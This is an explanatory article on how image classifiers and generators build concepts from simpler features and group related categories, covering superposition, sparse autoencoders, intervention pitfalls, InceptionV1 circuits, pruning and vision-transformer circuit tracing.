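# How Image Networks Build Concepts from Parts and Group Related Categories

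## What it means for an image feature to have parts or sub-kinds

Image networks are neural networks that classify, describe or generate pictures. A classifier takes in the colour values of a photograph and returns a score for each category on a list. A generator turns random numbers, often together with a written prompt, into a new picture. Both compute many layers of intermediate numbers between input and output, and some of these numbers rise and fall with things people can name, such as an edge at a certain angle, a wheel or a dog. Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by studying what makes these numbers change and how the network uses them.

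Researchers often call the result a hierarchy of concepts. "Hierarchy" can refer to several claims, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another. A single photograph of a Pembroke corgi standing on grass is enough to distinguish these claims.

### Layers, units and features

A network processes the corgi photo layer by layer. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit, or neuron. In the classifier that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines, a unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Training sets the weights. An earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A circuit is a small set of features in successive layers, together with the weights between them.

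If a layer has 1,000 units, its activations for the corgi photo are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that responds to a describable property of the image. The direction may coincide with a single unit or involve many. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activations as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength. For the corgi photo, the sum might include a lot of "fur", a fair amount of "grass" and some "pointed ear". Although the features combine by simple addition, the calculation of each strength from the pixels can be as complicated as the network allows.

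### Built from, part of, kind of

The built-from claim is that the network calculates its corgi feature from simpler features in earlier layers. The part-of claim is that some features correspond to the corgi's head, legs and tail, and relate to the corgi feature as those parts relate to the animal. The kind-of claim is that the corgi, beagle and poodle features all have a broader dog feature as their parent.

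An image feature can be built from simpler features that don't detect parts of the object. A corgi feature could draw on a patch of lawn, an orange tint and a soft blur behind the animal, which are all simpler than a corgi but not parts of one. A classic account of deep learning doesn't separate being built from something and having it as a part. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described a layer that detects edges, a layer that detects arrangements of edges, another that assembles these into parts of familiar objects, and later ones that detect objects as combinations of parts. Some features may work like that, but the computation doesn't require it. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, insist that the parts in a part-whole hierarchy are objects in their own right, as a door is within a house, while the layered features of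 an ordinary network need not be.

The kind-of relation doesn't determine which feature comes in an earlier layer either. A network could compute a general dog feature and then narrow it to "corgi" using evidence about ears and legs. It could also compute a feature for every breed and add these up into "dog", in which case the general feature appears later than the specific ones.

The part and sub-kind relations sometimes overlap. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) notes that a hooked beak is a part of a bird and also defines a type of bird. A corgi's short legs are a similar case. Hinton proposed a network, not yet built, that gives each level of the part-whole hierarchy its own section of the vector and then divides each section by type, from general to specific. Hinton also doubts that types form a tree, because dogs inherit many properties from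 canines, as wolves do, and many others from pets, as cats do.

"Compositional" means more than "built from parts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional principle for language, which is that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. By analogy, an image feature is compositional if its response to the whole depends on the parts and on how they are arranged. If a feature responds just as strongly after the corgi's legs are cut out of the photo and pasted above its head, it depends on an inventory of parts, not on their arrangement. Greff and colleagues show that an inventory of colours and shapes is the same for a red apple beside a green pear as for a green apple beside a red pear, because it omits which colour belongs to which fruit.

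### ImageNet, WordNet and the types of network

Testing a kind-of claim requires a hierarchy of categories for comparison, which researchers usually take from WordNet, a database of English from Princeton University. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, called synsets, and uses different links between them for kinds and parts. Hyponymy links a kind to its broader category, such as sugar maple to maple, and meronymy links a part to its whole, such as brim to hat (Miller, 1995).

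ImageNet attaches photographs to the kind-of tree. It holds more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories, according to *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017). Most experiments use data from a competition based on ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), 1,281,167 training images. Pembroke corgi is one of the 1,000 categories. WordNet places it under corgi, and corgi under dog, but neither corgi nor dog is on the list. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers chose categories so that none is an ancestor of another. The labels alone therefore don't show a classifier that a Pembroke corgi and a beagle are both dogs. They also don't mark heads or legs, so part-of claims need other data.

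The tree organises words, and it fits pictures unevenly. *BREEDS* (2020) found the branch under "dog" 25 times larger than the branch under "cat". The competition made the imbalance worse in 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts more than 100 dog breeds among the 1,000 categories, and only three categories in the "person" branch (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Dogs are therefore the best-studied case in this field, but probably an unusual one, because training on ImageNet rewards fine detail about dogs far more than about most things.

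A network's training data determines how much of the category tree it is exposed to. A convolutional classifier slides small grids of weights across the picture, so each of its units, or channels, detects the same pattern at every position. InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, is a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. It keeps one vector for each square (a patch token) and one for the whole image (the class token), and information passes between these vectors at every layer. CLIP, from OpenAI, trains an image network and a text network to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Captions contain "dog" as well as "corgi", so CLIP also receives words for the broader categories.

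DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, is trained on images without any text. *DINO-QPM* (2026) describes its training method as self-distillation without labels, in which a student copy of the network learns to match a teacher copy on different views of the same picture. *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation* (2024) reports that the curated training set contains around 140 million images. If dog breeds lie close together in DINOv2, the cause must be how the pictures look or how people selected them.

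The generators come in two types. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, usually guided by a prompt such as "a corgi on grass".

### Superposition

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't find a network's features simply by going through its units. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated pictures to make it fire as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shape common to all of them. Such units make circuits hard to read because, when a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands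 for 25 possible connections.

One explanation is superposition, in which the layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

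The pentagon fits five features into two dimensions, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, measuring along the others gives 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two corners further away. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small threshold removes the 0.31. But if two features that aren't neighbours are both on at strength 1, the corner between them reads 0.62 even though its own feature is absent. Rare features are seldom on together, so for them the saving in space outweighs these errors. Real layers have far more room. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$.

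How far this carries over to large image networks is less settled. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Olah and colleagues did find a car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal spreads, one layer later, over units that mostly respond to dogs. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that a polysemantic unit is not proof by itself, because a unit can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

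### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network for pulling mixed features apart. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the basic version. Given a vector $x$ of $n$ activations, an encoder computes the strengths $z$ of $d$ features, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation of $x$:

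$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to lower the loss

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, a weight that the researcher chooses, and it drives most strengths to zero. The dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions. Olson and colleagues used 12,288 features in their SAEs on DINOv2, eight for each number in the class token.

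Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three directions of length one: "dog" (1, 0), "short legs" (0, 1) and "corgi" (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (−1, 2). The corgi photo produces the activations (3, 4). The encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction with a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Activating "dog" at 3 and "short legs" at 4 would also reconstruct the photo's activations perfectly, but with a loss of 0.7.

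So the penalty favours the single specific feature. For a long-legged dog with activations (3, 0), the same encoder gives (3, 0, 0), and the dog feature fires as it should. It does not fire for the corgi, although a corgi is a dog. This fault is known as absorption, and it means that an SAE's dictionary is partly a product of the penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that these methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not show that the layer had stored them in superposition. The same review nonetheless reports that many SAE features are much closer to a single meaning than individual units are.

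### Ablation, insertion and steering

If an SAE feature fires on nearly every corgi photo, it might detect corgis or just orange fur. Olah and colleagues mention a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector as features that could correlate strongly while being importantly different. More photos, chosen to separate fur from dog, help show what the feature responds to. But later layers might not use even a perfect corgi detector's signal, so researchers have to change the signal to learn what the network does with it.

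Ablation sets the feature to zero and runs the remaining layers again. If the score for Pembroke corgi falls and the score for tabby cat does not, the later layers were using the feature for corgis. Insertion writes the feature into the activations of a picture that lacks it, such as an empty lawn, to test whether the corgi score rises. Steering raises or lowers a feature by a chosen amount, and in an image generator the effect appears in the generated picture.

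Each claim about hierarchy needs its own ablation test. For a built-from claim, a researcher ablates a snout feature and checks whether the activation of a head feature in the next layer changes. For a kind-of claim, the researcher ablates a "dog" feature and checks whether the scores for corgis and beagles both fall while the score for cats does not. Part-of claims are harder to test because ablating a lawn feature could also lower the corgi score, even though a lawn is not part of a corgi. The researcher therefore also has to show that the feature fires where the part is. In all three tests, an ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous because another feature may carry the same information.

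Interventions have their own weakness, because they can put a layer into a state that no real photograph produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1, and two pictures give (1, 0) and (0, 1), both on the edge. Copying the first unit's value from the first picture into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and well outside the disc. The proof extends to almost any shape except a box aligned with the units. This drift from natural activations is also common in practice, and Grant and colleagues measured it even when the only change was to replace activations with their SAE reconstructions.

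Some of this drift is harmless. If the next layer's weights $W$ cancel the added vector $v$, so that $Wv = 0$, nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call the drift pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. The output may then be exactly what the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. Results from large changes to a feature deserve the most suspicion, and some published experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15. The damage is sometimes visible in an image generator's output. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, found that steering ordinary SAE features tended to give noisier pictures. A classifier returns only scores, which don't reveal this kind of damage.

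We don't know how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason, and the best counts come from language models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. Methods that search for an effective direction readily found these pathways. On a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes ran mainly through the more detectable types of planted pathway. Distance from the nearest natural activations, the obvious warning sign, was worse than chance at identifying the false successes on that task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on units outside their normal range, but the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. These checks can still miss cases where every unit stays within its normal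 range but the combination is unnatural.

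## InceptionV1: curves, dog heads and cars built from simpler detectors

In 2020, Olah and colleagues directly examined the claim that networks build complex features from simpler ones. They chose units in successive layers of InceptionV1, worked out what each unit responds to, and then used the weights between them to see how earlier units combine to form later ones. Their three main circuits detect curves, dog heads and cars. The evidence is strongest for curves, which appear only a few layers after the pixels, and weakens as the features become more complex.

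### How a grid of weights detects a curve

The curve units are in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. If a picture contains a wheel, one unit fires at the top of the rim, another at the left side, and so on around the circle.

InceptionV1's curve detectors get their main inputs from line detectors and rougher curve detectors in earlier layers. The network is convolutional, so an earlier unit connects to a later one through a grid of weights (5×5 here), with one weight for each position around the later unit's centre. Olah and colleagues found that when both units respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with zeros or small negative weights around them. When the earlier unit responds most strongly to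 the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative. At every point on the path, a small curve that runs along it (a tangent curve) excites the later unit, and one that bends the other way inhibits it.

Made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose the later unit responds to arches, like the top of a wheel. $W_{\text{arch}}$ holds its weights from an earlier, rougher arch unit, and $W_{\text{cup}}$ its weights from an earlier unit for upside-down arches:

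$$W_{\text{arch}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&2&2&2&0\\ 2&-1&-1&-1&2\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{\text{cup}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&-2&-2&-2&0\\ -2&0&0&0&-2\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A smooth arch activates the earlier arch unit at strength 1 in the five positions with weight 2, so the later unit receives 10. A scalloped edge that follows the same path, but whose small pieces all sag like cups, activates the cup unit at those five positions. The sum is then −10, which ReLU turns into 0. A straight line along the second row looks slightly like both shapes. If it activates both earlier units at 0.3, their contributions of 1.8 and −1.8 cancel. Moving the smooth arch down one row puts three of its pieces on weights of −1 and two on zeros, so the output after ReLU is again 0. The copy of the unit one position lower now fires instead.

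Turning both grids by 90 degrees would produce a unit that detects the side of the wheel. The real weights rotate with the curve's orientation in much the same way. If two units prefer similar but not identical orientations, the weights between them are often larger on the side of the curve where their orientations match more closely.

The published grids simplify the network slightly. This part of InceptionV1 first reduces many channels to a few and then applies the 5×5 grid. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two steps together and ignored the ReLU between them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where such a shortcut misleads. Some boundary detectors respond to a change between coarse and fine texture in either direction. A fine-texture unit two layers back excites them by one route and inhibits them by another, so the multiplied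 weights are nearly zero even though the unit strongly influences the detectors in both cases.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Explaining how a network combines simpler detectors depends on correctly identifying what each one detects, so Olah and colleagues collected seven kinds of evidence that the curve units detect curves. Four come from how the units behave and three from the circuit.

To test the units' behaviour, the researchers first generated pictures that make a unit fire as strongly as possible, and these pictures showed curves. The ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most also had curves at the expected orientation, while those that activated it moderately had flatter or tilted curves. But a unit that fires for photographs of clocks might be responding to something other than their curves, so the researchers also drew artificial curves on various backgrounds. The units fired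 only near the expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. As the photographs turned, that unit's activation gradually faded while its neighbour's in the family rose, and this pattern continued from unit to unit through a full turn.

They argued from the circuit that the incoming weights are a sensible way to detect curves, and that the units in the next layer that use the curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded solid shapes. They also set the weights by hand. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, building up to curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested the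 handmade units on drawn curves and found that they approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade units handle colour and texture less well than the trained ones.

The handmade version is the most persuasive evidence on the list because it could easily have failed. It shows that combining lines and rough curves in this way is enough to make a curve detector, but it can't rule out that the trained units also do something else. Olah and colleagues concede that some rare other stimulus might also activate them.

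None of the seven is an ablation, but this matters less for neighbouring layers, because a unit's input is a weighted sum and anyone with the weights can calculate the effect of removing one earlier unit. In the toy example, ablating the cup unit would raise the later unit's response from 0 to 1.8 when the input is a straight line. The ReLUs make such predictions much harder over several layers, and the dog-head circuit spans four layers.

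### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1, which has to tell over a hundred dog breeds apart, has many units for dogs. Olah asks how anyone can know that one of them, unit 409 in layer mixed4b, detects heads rather than snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The picture generated for this unit combines snout, eyes and fur in roughly the layout of a head, which suggests that it detects heads.

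Over three layers, Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and the other for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other. Later units then respond to either direction, a pattern that the researchers call "unioning over cases". A stripped-down version, with $l$ and $r$ as the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, looks like this:

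$$\text{head} = \text{ReLU}(l - r) + \text{ReLU}(r - l)$$

For a dog facing left, with $l = 5$ and $r = 1$, the result is 4. For a dog facing right, the values are swapped and the result is also 4. A heap of eyes and snouts that gives 5 for both directions scores 0. The real inhibition is less complete, but Olah and colleagues note that the circuit partly shares this either-but-not-both behavior.

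Position matters inside each pathway too. The units for a head with a neck receive positive input from head units only on the side where the head should be. In the union step, the weights for the two directions spread from the centre differently, so the snout can end up at the same point whichever way the dog faces. A network could have detected dog heads just by checking for eyes, fur and a snout somewhere nearby, and the researchers were surprised that training had found the more elaborate solution. The built-from and part-of relations coincide in this circuit, which is unusual. Eyes and snouts are parts of a head, and the network computes the head unit's value from eye and snout detectors, using weights that depend on position.

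Olah and colleagues briefly mention that eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head units by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. They don't say how much of the signal travels that way. If most of it does, a jumble of dog parts could still activate the head unit, and the left and right pathways would explain only a minor part of its behaviour.

Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck unit caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. So the later layers use the unit, and the direct routes can't fully replace it. This intervention is evidence about what the unit is for, but it doesn't test whether the unit gets its value in the way the diagram describes.

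### A car, and what happens to it one layer later

The car unit is in layer mixed4c. Olah and colleagues found that its weights favour windows in the upper part of its 5×5 grid and wheels in the lower part. Voss and colleagues checked this by generating a picture for each position in the grid, using all of the incoming weights at that position, and the pictures showed windows above wheels. This is another part-of relation in which the arrangement of the parts matters. An upside-down car should therefore activate the unit only weakly, at least through these weights.

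The next layer has no dedicated car unit. The car signal is in superposition there, spread over units that mostly detect dogs, which makes the circuit harder to trace upwards. The published circuit connects wheels and windows to a car unit but ends well short of any ImageNet category. No single unit connects that car unit to the scores for taxis or sports cars.

### What reading by hand leaves out

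The researchers chose these circuits because they were interesting and legible, and nobody knows how typical they are. Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of the units in the first five layers. Those layers contain only 1,056 units, so his estimate implies that the group understood about a quarter of the units in the rest of the network, presumably the easier ones.

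The explanation also depends on which connections are included. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) uses the car as its example. The diagram shows connections from windows, wheels and car bodies and omits every other connection into the unit, which leaves open how closely a unit with only these inputs would match the original. The account also explains the car unit using detectors from the previous layer, and the wheel detector itself still needs an explanation.

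Voss and colleagues had raised the same worry about their own work. They generally looked at the largest weights, but each unit also has many small ones, too many to inspect. They say they don't know how much these matter, and they think polysemantic units may be a sign that the small weights matter a good deal. A feature spread thinly over forty units, for example, would show up as forty small weights.

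The method is also slow. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes manual reading as impractical for large models. Later researchers have tried to replace the hand-picked units, the hand-picked connections or both.

### Curve features that no single unit carries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be used to look for features spread over several units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used them to re-examine the best-known family, the curve detectors. Gorton trained SAEs on the same five early layers, using around 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs for each. For mixed3b, the dictionary was eight times as large as the part of the layer that holds most of the curve units.

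Olah and colleagues had described the curve units as covering all 360 degrees. But Gorton showed the network drawn curves and found orientations at which no curve unit responded well. Some SAE features closely matched the known units, and others filled several of these gaps. The network had already been detecting curves at those angles, but no one could have found the signal by examining individual units.

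Gorton also analyzed a polysemantic unit, number 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. To test whether the third feature was an error, Gorton trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. The double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. A high penalty discourages the SAE from describing one curve with two features at once, so we would expect this result if the double feature was an error. The evidence is only moderately strong, since the penalty shapes every SAE dictionary.

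The paper calls itself a very early report, gives examples rather than counts, and finds features within layers without tracing the connections between them. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, traced one circuit through layers mixed4b to mixed4d by ablating the activations most closely related to a feature, finding the activations in the next layer that changed most, and matching these to a feature there. Features for animals facing left and animals facing right led to one for animal faces, much like the union that Olah and colleagues had found with units. The face feature then led to features for fluffy white dog fur and for dog legs. Faces are not parts of legs, but a plausible explanation for the link is that a nearby face makes it more likely that a furry vertical shape is a dog's leg. If so, a later feature can use an earlier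 one as context rather than as a component. However, this is only one circuit, and Bozoukov does not report how large the changes were.

People had sorted the units into families by eye, so it was unclear whether curve features form a natural family or just a convenient one. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the sorting. A group crosscoder is an SAE variant that takes the activations for one picture and predicts the activations for transformed versions of it, here 32 versions made by rotating and mirroring. Two features belong together if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. On mixed3b, the resulting clusters largely matched the handmade families and were more distinct than those from an ordinary SAE. The method also showed, without having this geometry built in, that curve features return to their starting point only after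 a full turn, while a line feature does so after half a turn.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) doubt that separate curve features exist. As a curve slowly rotates, the layer's activations move along a continuous path, which they call a curve manifold. On this view, each curve unit and each SAE feature responds to one stretch of the path, and the gaps that Gorton filled are places where no unit happened to be centred. Fel and colleagues used a dictionary made of small blocks of directions. It penalises the number of blocks in use but lets the activations vary freely inside each block. In a test on artificial data with known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. Curves would still be built from lines on this view, but the count of ten curve detectors would reflect how finely the path is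 divided.

### Pruning everything a feature does not need

Hamblin and colleagues chose connections by measurement rather than by hand. They worked mostly with AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For a chosen unit, they scored every earlier kernel (the grid of weights between one unit and another) by multiplying the kernel's output by the amount the chosen unit's activation would change if that output changed slightly. They kept the highest-scoring kernels, deleted the others without retraining, and compared the unit's activations before and after the deletion on 2,000 images, two from each category.

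For one unit in the third layer, 13 of the 12,864 earlier kernels were enough to closely reproduce its original activations, so the whole path from the pixels fits in one diagram. The unit mainly responds to a magenta dot right of centre, although the picture generated from the full network suggested something much more complicated. Other units needed far more kernels. In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparse weights, all 896 units of the last three convolutional layers could lose half of their kernels and still have activations that correlated above 0.99 with the originals. With fewer kernels, the results varied widely.

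The same method can find a circuit that preserves a unit's response to only some images. One unit in the fifth layer fires for terrier faces and also for metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The circuit that preserved its response to terriers did not preserve its response to cylinders, as it would have if some hidden common property explained both. The circuits for the two kinds of image shared their first-layer kernels and then diverged. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues split the same images at random into two mixed halves, and the circuits for those halves were nearly identical. This polysemantic unit therefore builds its two responses from different sets of simpler detectors. Olah and colleagues had inferred something similar for the mixture of cars and dogs but had not tested it.

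Hamblin and colleagues also studied a circle detector in the fourth layer. They showed it quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and rotations, then pruned the network to preserve the detector's response to a single arc. The remaining circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes, but only at that rotation, and the circuit for another rotation shared less than a tenth of its kernels. Right-angled corners lowered the detector's activation, again through separate circuits for different rotations. So the circle detector adds arcs and subtracts corners, much as a curve unit adds tangent curves and subtracts opposite ones.

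These circuits start at the pixels and stop at units in the middle or upper layers. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extends pruning to the category scores. On a test of how well a circuit can stand in for the original output, a median of 5% of the connections reached 85% of the unpruned network's result. The result often improved with pruning at first, and peaked at a median of 188% of the original with about 13% of the connections left. The proposed explanation is that the full network uses inhibition to resolve conflicts between competing pathways, and pruning removes some of those pathways. If that is right, a small circuit that reproduces a category's score can still leave out a large part of what the network does. Circuits for different categories overlapped by anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

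### Tracing concepts from the first layers to the category

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis stopped analyzing single units and automated the whole procedure, from early layers to the final score. The method starts with photographs of one category. In the highest layer under study, it groups image positions with similar activations into regions. It then divides each region using the activations of the layer below, and repeats this for each lower layer. Finally, it cuts out every region, blanks the rest of the picture, runs the cut-outs through the network, and groups similar ones across all photographs, treating each group as a concept.

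The method connects an earlier concept to a later one by shifting the earlier layer's activations slightly in the direction of the earlier concept and calculating whether this moves the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. The connection's weight is the share of the later concept's cut-outs for which it does, so 45 out of 50 gives a weight of 0.9. The weight measures how consistently the shift has this effect, not how large the effect is.

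In VGG16, another convolutional classifier, concepts for wheels and asphalt combine into "wheel on the road", which contributes to the category "tow truck". Like the lawn behind the corgi, the asphalt contributes to the category without being part of the object. In InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the method traced the category "jay" through three layers. The first had concepts for colours and bits of bird, and the second had concepts for bird parts, branches and leaves. The last had one concept for blue jays and another for other jays, a distinction that isn't in the labels.

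Kowal and colleagues also counted concepts and the connections between them, which wasn't possible with circuits read by hand. In three networks, the number of concepts per category, averaged over ten categories, rose to a peak of around 20 at 30% to 40% of the way through. It then fell to about two by the last layer, typically the object and its background. The number of concepts therefore doesn't simply shrink as simple pieces combine into larger ones. In most layers, concepts had between 5 and 15 connections.

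In a test on 50 categories, suppressing a randomly chosen concept in each of four layers reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions did, and concepts with stronger paths to the category also tended to give it higher scores. These results support the concepts and, more loosely, the weights of the connections between them. They do not support the nesting of small regions inside large ones, which the method would produce in any network because it cuts each region out of the one above it. *Granular Concept Circuits* adds that the connectome does not fully explain which components of the network carry each concept, so it maps the concepts but does not show the mechanism, which the weight grids did. Mapping all the layers for one category took 36 hours on average, compared with 15 minutes for four layers.

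### From lines to curves in a vision transformer

Olah and colleagues also saw curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and suspected that the same features and circuits form in most image networks. They called their evidence anecdotal, and all of these networks were convolutional. Vision transformers use no sliding 5×5 grids after they first cut the image into squares, so they might not build curves the same way.

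*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They respond to different angles and together cover the full circle. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of this model and two other vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, and annotated about 6,600 features by hand. People who didn't know whether they were judging a feature or a single unit found the features easier to interpret in every layer, though the difference was smallest in the middle layers.

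They then used gradients to estimate the effect of each connection and find the features in each earlier layer that contribute most to a chosen later feature. A feature that responds to the upper half of a curve was built in a familiar way. Colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines combine into a simple curve detector, and lines and curves together produce the more complex curve feature.

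The same procedure extends to a whole category. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contributed features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that fires only for Granny Smiths combined colour and shape. Green and round are properties of an apple rather than parts of it, so this hierarchy builds a concept from simpler features, but hardly any of them represent its parts.

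The team tested such circuits for faithfulness and causality on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness measures how much of the category score remains when the network keeps only the circuit's features, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Causality measures how far the activations of the circuit's later features fall when the researchers ablate its earlier ones, so it comes closer to directly testing whether the later features are built from the earlier ones.

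| | Label-trained ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, single units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality, SAE features | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The causality figures deserve more attention than the impressive faithfulness figures. Ablating the earlier features removes a little over half of the later activation, but ablating random features removes about a third. Part of the remaining difference may come from the same feature carrying over between layers, not from building new ones. A transformer passes each layer's vectors to the next and adds to them, and the team found that strongly connected features in successive layers often point in nearly the same direction. For example, "green" in layer 4 and "green"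 in layer 5 may well be the same signal.

The method also averages each feature over all positions in the picture to keep the circuits small. A circuit for a car could show wheels and windows, but not that the windows are above the wheels, which was the most interesting thing about the car unit in InceptionV1. The method doesn't explain the role of attention, the operation that moves information between the squares. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska, 2026) instead traces connections between attention heads and other components. It compares a photograph with a copy in which software has painted over the object, and restores the original signal only along the connections in a candidate circuit.

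The 2025 circuits can reveal when a category's feature relies on misleading cues. In the label-trained transformer, the feature for freight cars draws on features for containers, wheels and graffiti, the last because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. The researchers ablated misleading features like the graffiti one for seven categories. The network's ability to tell real members of a category from pictures with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while its overall ImageNet accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%.

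## Scene networks: switching object units off and on

Olah and colleagues chose individual units in InceptionV1 and read their weights by hand. David Bau and colleagues at MIT instead scored every unit in a layer automatically against a long list of named things, then switched some units off or on to see how the network used them. They worked mainly with scenes such as kitchens, churches and ski resorts. The parts of a scene are mostly whole objects with familiar names, but the training images are labeled only by scene, so if a scene classifier has a unit for trees, it developed that unit without any label for trees.

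### Scoring a unit against a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of photographs called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. They ran the photographs through a classifier and marked the positions where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared this active region with the outline of every concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

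$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both}}$$

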